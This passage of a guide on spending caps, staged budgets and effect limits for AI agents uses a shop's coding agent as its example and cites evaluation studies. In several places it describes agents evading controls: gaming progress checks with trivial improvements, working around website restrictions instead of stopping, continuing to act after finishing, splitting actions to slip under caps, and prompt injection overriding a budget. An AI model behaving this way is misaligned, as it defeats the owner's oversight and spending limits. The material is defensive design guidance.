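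Basing the cap on the tolerable loss gives $20, and basing it on the 99th percentile of run costs gives $96. The stuck runs determine the $96 figure, so a cap at that level would stop none of them early. Leaving them out of the sample gives a cap just above $90, which saves only a few dollars on each stuck run. The $20 cap saves $76 on each stuck run but also cuts off every large job.

The company can avoid the choice by releasing the money in stages. A run starts with $20 and gets another $20 only after a program outside the agent has confirmed progress, for example because more of a fixed list of tests now pass. A large job needs five stages. If the five stuck runs never made any progress, the results would be:

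| Rule | Jobs finished | Total cost | Cost per finished job |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $20 cap | 85 | $725 | $8.53 |
| $95 cap | 95 | $1,800 | $18.95 |
| Stages of $20 | 95 | $1,425 | $15.00 |

The last column is close to cost per success, a measure that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026). Cost per success is high when the budget is too small for any attempt to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra money mostly prolongs attempts that will fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the budget where this cost is lowest.

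In the table, that would mean choosing the $20 cap and giving up on large jobs. AISI calculated its curves for groups of difficult tasks, and the company should likewise treat large jobs separately. A person should decide which jobs count as large, since an agent could otherwise call every job large.

Stages don't suit work that shows no progress until the end, such as tracking down an obscure bug. An agent could also earn new stages with trivial improvements, so the company still needs a maximum, which in this example is five stages or $100.

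An agent's own prediction that it will fail can also help decide when to stop, as long as it can only shorten a run. Lin and colleagues found that stopping when a model rated its task impossible cut token use in failed runs by 28–64%, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The warnings often came late. In runs that eventually failed, models still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

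### What a budget buys now

Several groups have measured how performance changes with the budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures the length of cybersecurity task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. In AISI's earlier tests, a run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

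The number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person would need to do it. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest jobs first. At the coding agent's average prices, $20 buys 8 million tokens, enough for jobs of perhaps a few hours.

Larger budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with budgets well above the usual ones:

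| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

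The usual budgets for the two software tests were already large, which explains part of the difference. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

When quality can improve gradually, most of the gain tends to come early. In *Infrathon* (2026), agents that tuned whole AI computing systems reached 90% of their final performance after a median of 41% of the budget. An owner might settle for half the budget for that kind of work, but a job that either works or doesn't may need all of it.

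Some jobs that agents finish are expensive by the standards of a year or two ago. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which asks agents to rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. A $100 cap would have stopped that run, as well as another that lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The longer run was on one of the largest programs, none of which any model had managed to rebuild, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

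Tokens may also be a small part of the cost. METR (2026) let agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. Computer time for experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and a token cap would not have limited it. METR estimated that agents were better value than people only up to a point between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model.

These figures go out of date quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold per year. At that rate, $20 now buys what $100 to $200 bought a year ago. Models can also do more with a fixed number of tokens than they used to. With 50 million tokens, one recent model in AISI's tests could handle tasks of about 4 hours, compared with 14 hours for the best model.

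As models improve, a cap in tokens or dollars allows more work each year, including harmful work, even if nobody changes the number. A cap on effects, such as a limit of ten emails, still allows only ten. A better agent might write a more damaging email, but it can't reach more people without using more of the allowance. An owner who relies on a dollar cap to limit what an agent can do should review it with every new model, while a cap on effects needs changing only when the company's tolerance for loss changes.

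### Agents that know their budget

One option is to tell the agent its budget and let it economise. In a 2024 study called TALE, Han and colleagues found that asking a model to answer within a stated number of tokens shortened its reasoning with little loss of accuracy. But when the limit was unrealistically small, the model often wrote more than it did with a moderate limit, an effect they called *token elasticity*.

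*Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), by researchers at Google and the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports a different problem with standard tool-using agents, which often searched superficially and left extra tool calls unused. The paper's Budget Tracker shows the agent how much of its budget remains, partly so that the agent will use more of it.

Nabi and colleagues tested whether telling agents their cap helps when a program also enforces it. Agents told the cap solved 57.9% of tasks, compared with 60.7% for agents whose prompt instead contained an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out a large benefit. Both groups did better than agents with no added sentence, so without the irrelevant sentence as a control, the improvement would have seemed to come from the budget information. A running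 countdown didn't help either. Stronger models might make better use of the information.

Other tests measured whether agents keep to a stated budget. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave every action a price and every task a budget. On questions that a cheap search could answer, Claude Sonnet exceeded the budget in 74% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 99%. GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem, using a necessary but expensive research tool in only 3% of cases when the budget became large enough to pay for it. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many agents that knew they had 5 million tokens ran out before submitting their work.

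An agent can keep using its budget after it finishes its task. *AgentDoG2* (2026) lists continuing to act after completing the task, or after using up the budget, as a form of loss of control. The DNA-analysis agent described earlier, for example, kept repeating tool calls after its work was done.

Anthropic also offers a budget countdown that its models can see, and calls it a "soft hint, not a hard cap". A model may exceed the budget to finish an action. If the budget is far too small for the job, the model may refuse to start or may deliver only part of the work. If a program summarises the history without passing on the remaining budget, the countdown restarts from the full total.

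All of this concerns agents that are trying to cooperate. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites, and in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent could also work around a budget that exists only in its prompt, and hostile text on a web page can contradict that budget. The program that enforces the budget therefore has to run outside the agent, with a ledger and settings that the agent can't change. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* gives the same advice. The agent can still see the balance, which may help it finish tidily.

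### When the budget runs out

The right response to an empty budget depends on what the agent is doing:

| Response | Suitable for | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Reading, drafting, suspected attacks | Half-finished work |
| Finish the current transaction | Database changes, payments with several parts | The agent treats everything as unfinished |
| Save the work and hand over | Long coding or research jobs | No money left for the handover |
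| Slow down | Heavy but legitimate use | The total keeps growing |
| Ask for more | Valuable work that is going well | A person approves out of habit |

**Half-finished work.** Suppose the coding agent is converting the shop's database to a new format. If it stops halfway, the shop may be unable to read either half. The conversion takes at most eight steps and undoing it takes three, so at $0.50 a step, the program should reserve $5.50 before the conversion starts. If less than that is available, the conversion doesn't start. The owner should list in advance which groups of actions count as transactions and how many steps each may take. Otherwise, the agent could keep running indefinitely by always having something to finish.

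Anthropic's Managed Agents service has a narrow version of this rule. When a run reaches its cap, the service still records the results of tools that were already running, but it rejects new instructions and makes no further model calls.

The program should reserve part of the budget so that the agent can hand over its work before the money runs out. Avilla's research agent, for example, stopped at twelve cents with nothing written. With a $20 budget, the program could stop new work at $19 and spend the last dollar on saving the files and writing a note about what is done, what is broken and what comes next.

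If the program slows the coding agent to a tenth of its normal pace when $4 remains, that money lasts more than three hours instead of twenty minutes, and someone has a better chance of noticing a problem. AWS recommends slowing down sustained heavy use and cutting off individual runs that are out of control. A hard cap is still necessary because a slowed agent keeps spending.

An agent's request for a larger budget should go through the program to a person, and should show the total spent so far, evidence of progress and the proposed new total. If requests showed only the increase, an agent could raise a $20 budget to $100 by asking for $5 sixteen times, without any single request looking large.

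### Refills, habits and exceptions

Anthropic's service can notify another program when a run reaches its cap, which is useful if that program alerts a person. If the program instead raises the cap by $20 each time, the cap no longer limits total spending, and the coding agent will again spend $96 overnight.

Scheduled jobs can have the same problem without anyone noticing. In Anthropic's service, a cap on a deployment (a setup that starts runs automatically) applies separately to each run. A nightly job with a $20 cap can therefore spend $600 in thirty days, so it also needs a monthly budget.

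The owner should also decide what happens to unspent money. If a $300 monthly budget carries over, three months without spending leave $1,200 available in the fourth. Restoring the balance to $300 each month is safer than adding $300 to whatever is left.

A person who approves every request for a larger budget has the same effect as an automatic refill, but with a delay. Volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues approved more than half of the unsafe requests they saw in ordinary prompts. Those requests were about data, not money, but people probably approve extra spending just as readily when nearly all earlier spending has been harmless. The owner can limit each run to one increase, send any further request to a second person and treat no answer as a refusal. Reducing the number of requests may help most, which is a reason not to set the original budget too low.

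Emergencies need a separate account. Suppose the shop goes down at night when the agent has no money left. If someone raises the main cap so the agent can fix it, the higher cap may stay in place for weeks. The company could instead keep $30 in an exceptions account that only a named person can open, for one stated purpose and one hour at a time. If that account is often empty, the normal budget is probably too small. The separate account also keeps emergency spending from inflating the next estimate of normal use.

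### A complete specification for the coding agent

Here is one way to combine these limits for the coding agent's month of maintenance work. The minute, day and whole-run limits work together as in the section on token buckets, with a smaller day bucket:

| What the program limits | Limit | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One model call | $0.50, reserved in advance | The program shortens or refuses the call |
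| Minute bucket | Holds $1, refills at 40 cents a minute | Calls wait, and the agents take turns |
| Day bucket | Holds $10, refills at $10 a day | Calls wait |
| Whole run | $300, the last $5 for handing over | The agent saves its work and pauses |
| Reading agent | $60 in all, from a bucket that holds $3 and refills at $3 a day | The reader waits, then stops |
| Emails | 10 recipients, two at once and then one a minute | A person decides |
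| Deletions | 50 records | A person decides |
| Purchases | $30, including future payments | A person decides |
| Risk of breaking the shop | 2% | Work continues only in the sandbox |
| Circuit breaker | Five identical results in a row, or 50 failures | The run pauses |
| All the company's agents | Twice each whole-run limit, no automatic refill | All runs pause |
| Exceptions | $30 in a separate account | No more exceptions |

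The agents also have their own project at the model provider, with a hard cap of $650 a month in case the program that keeps the ledgers has a bug.

An agent can't get around a cumulative budget by splitting an action into smaller ones. If it divides a $45 order into three orders of $15, the program allows two and refuses the third. If it tries to delete 500 records ten at a time, the program stops it after five requests. Combining actions doesn't help either, because one email to 200 people counts as 200 recipients. For a server that costs $12 a month, the program counts every month until a cancellation date that it enforces. Without that date, the company might still be paying for the server long after the run ended.

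**Pacing.** An agent that spends $10 every day never waits long for the day bucket to refill, but after 28 or 29 days it reaches $295 and hands over its work. Similarly, an agent limited to ten emails can't send an eleventh by spreading them over the month.

Twenty extra sub-agents would share the same $300 and the same rate-limit buckets, so adding them would not raise the limits. Only a person can start a new run. If someone started ten runs by mistake, those runs together could spend at most $600 on models and $60 on purchases, email at most 20 people and delete at most 100 records.

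**Bursts.** After a quiet weekend, the agents can spend $1 at once, $5 in the first ten minutes and about $10.42 in the first hour. Ten emails take at least eight minutes to go out. But a single request can delete fifty items, so the company needs a backup to restore them.

The reading agent is the most exposed to hostile instructions because it reads outside web pages. It can take $3 from the shared pool in about five minutes and $60 over the month, which leaves at least $240 for the other agents. Without its own daily limit, it could use up nearly all of the day bucket for five days. It has no permission to send email, delete records or buy anything, so it can't use up those allowances. It could still trip the circuit breaker and delay all the agents' work.

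With these limits in place, the agents can still spend the whole $300 without improving the shop. They can delete the fifty most important records, or send the full customer list to a wrong address, which uses only one of their ten allowed recipients. The 2% limit on risk is reliable only if the estimates behind it are accurate. The company will pay at most $360 for the run, including purchases and exceptions, but a leaked customer list could cost it far more.
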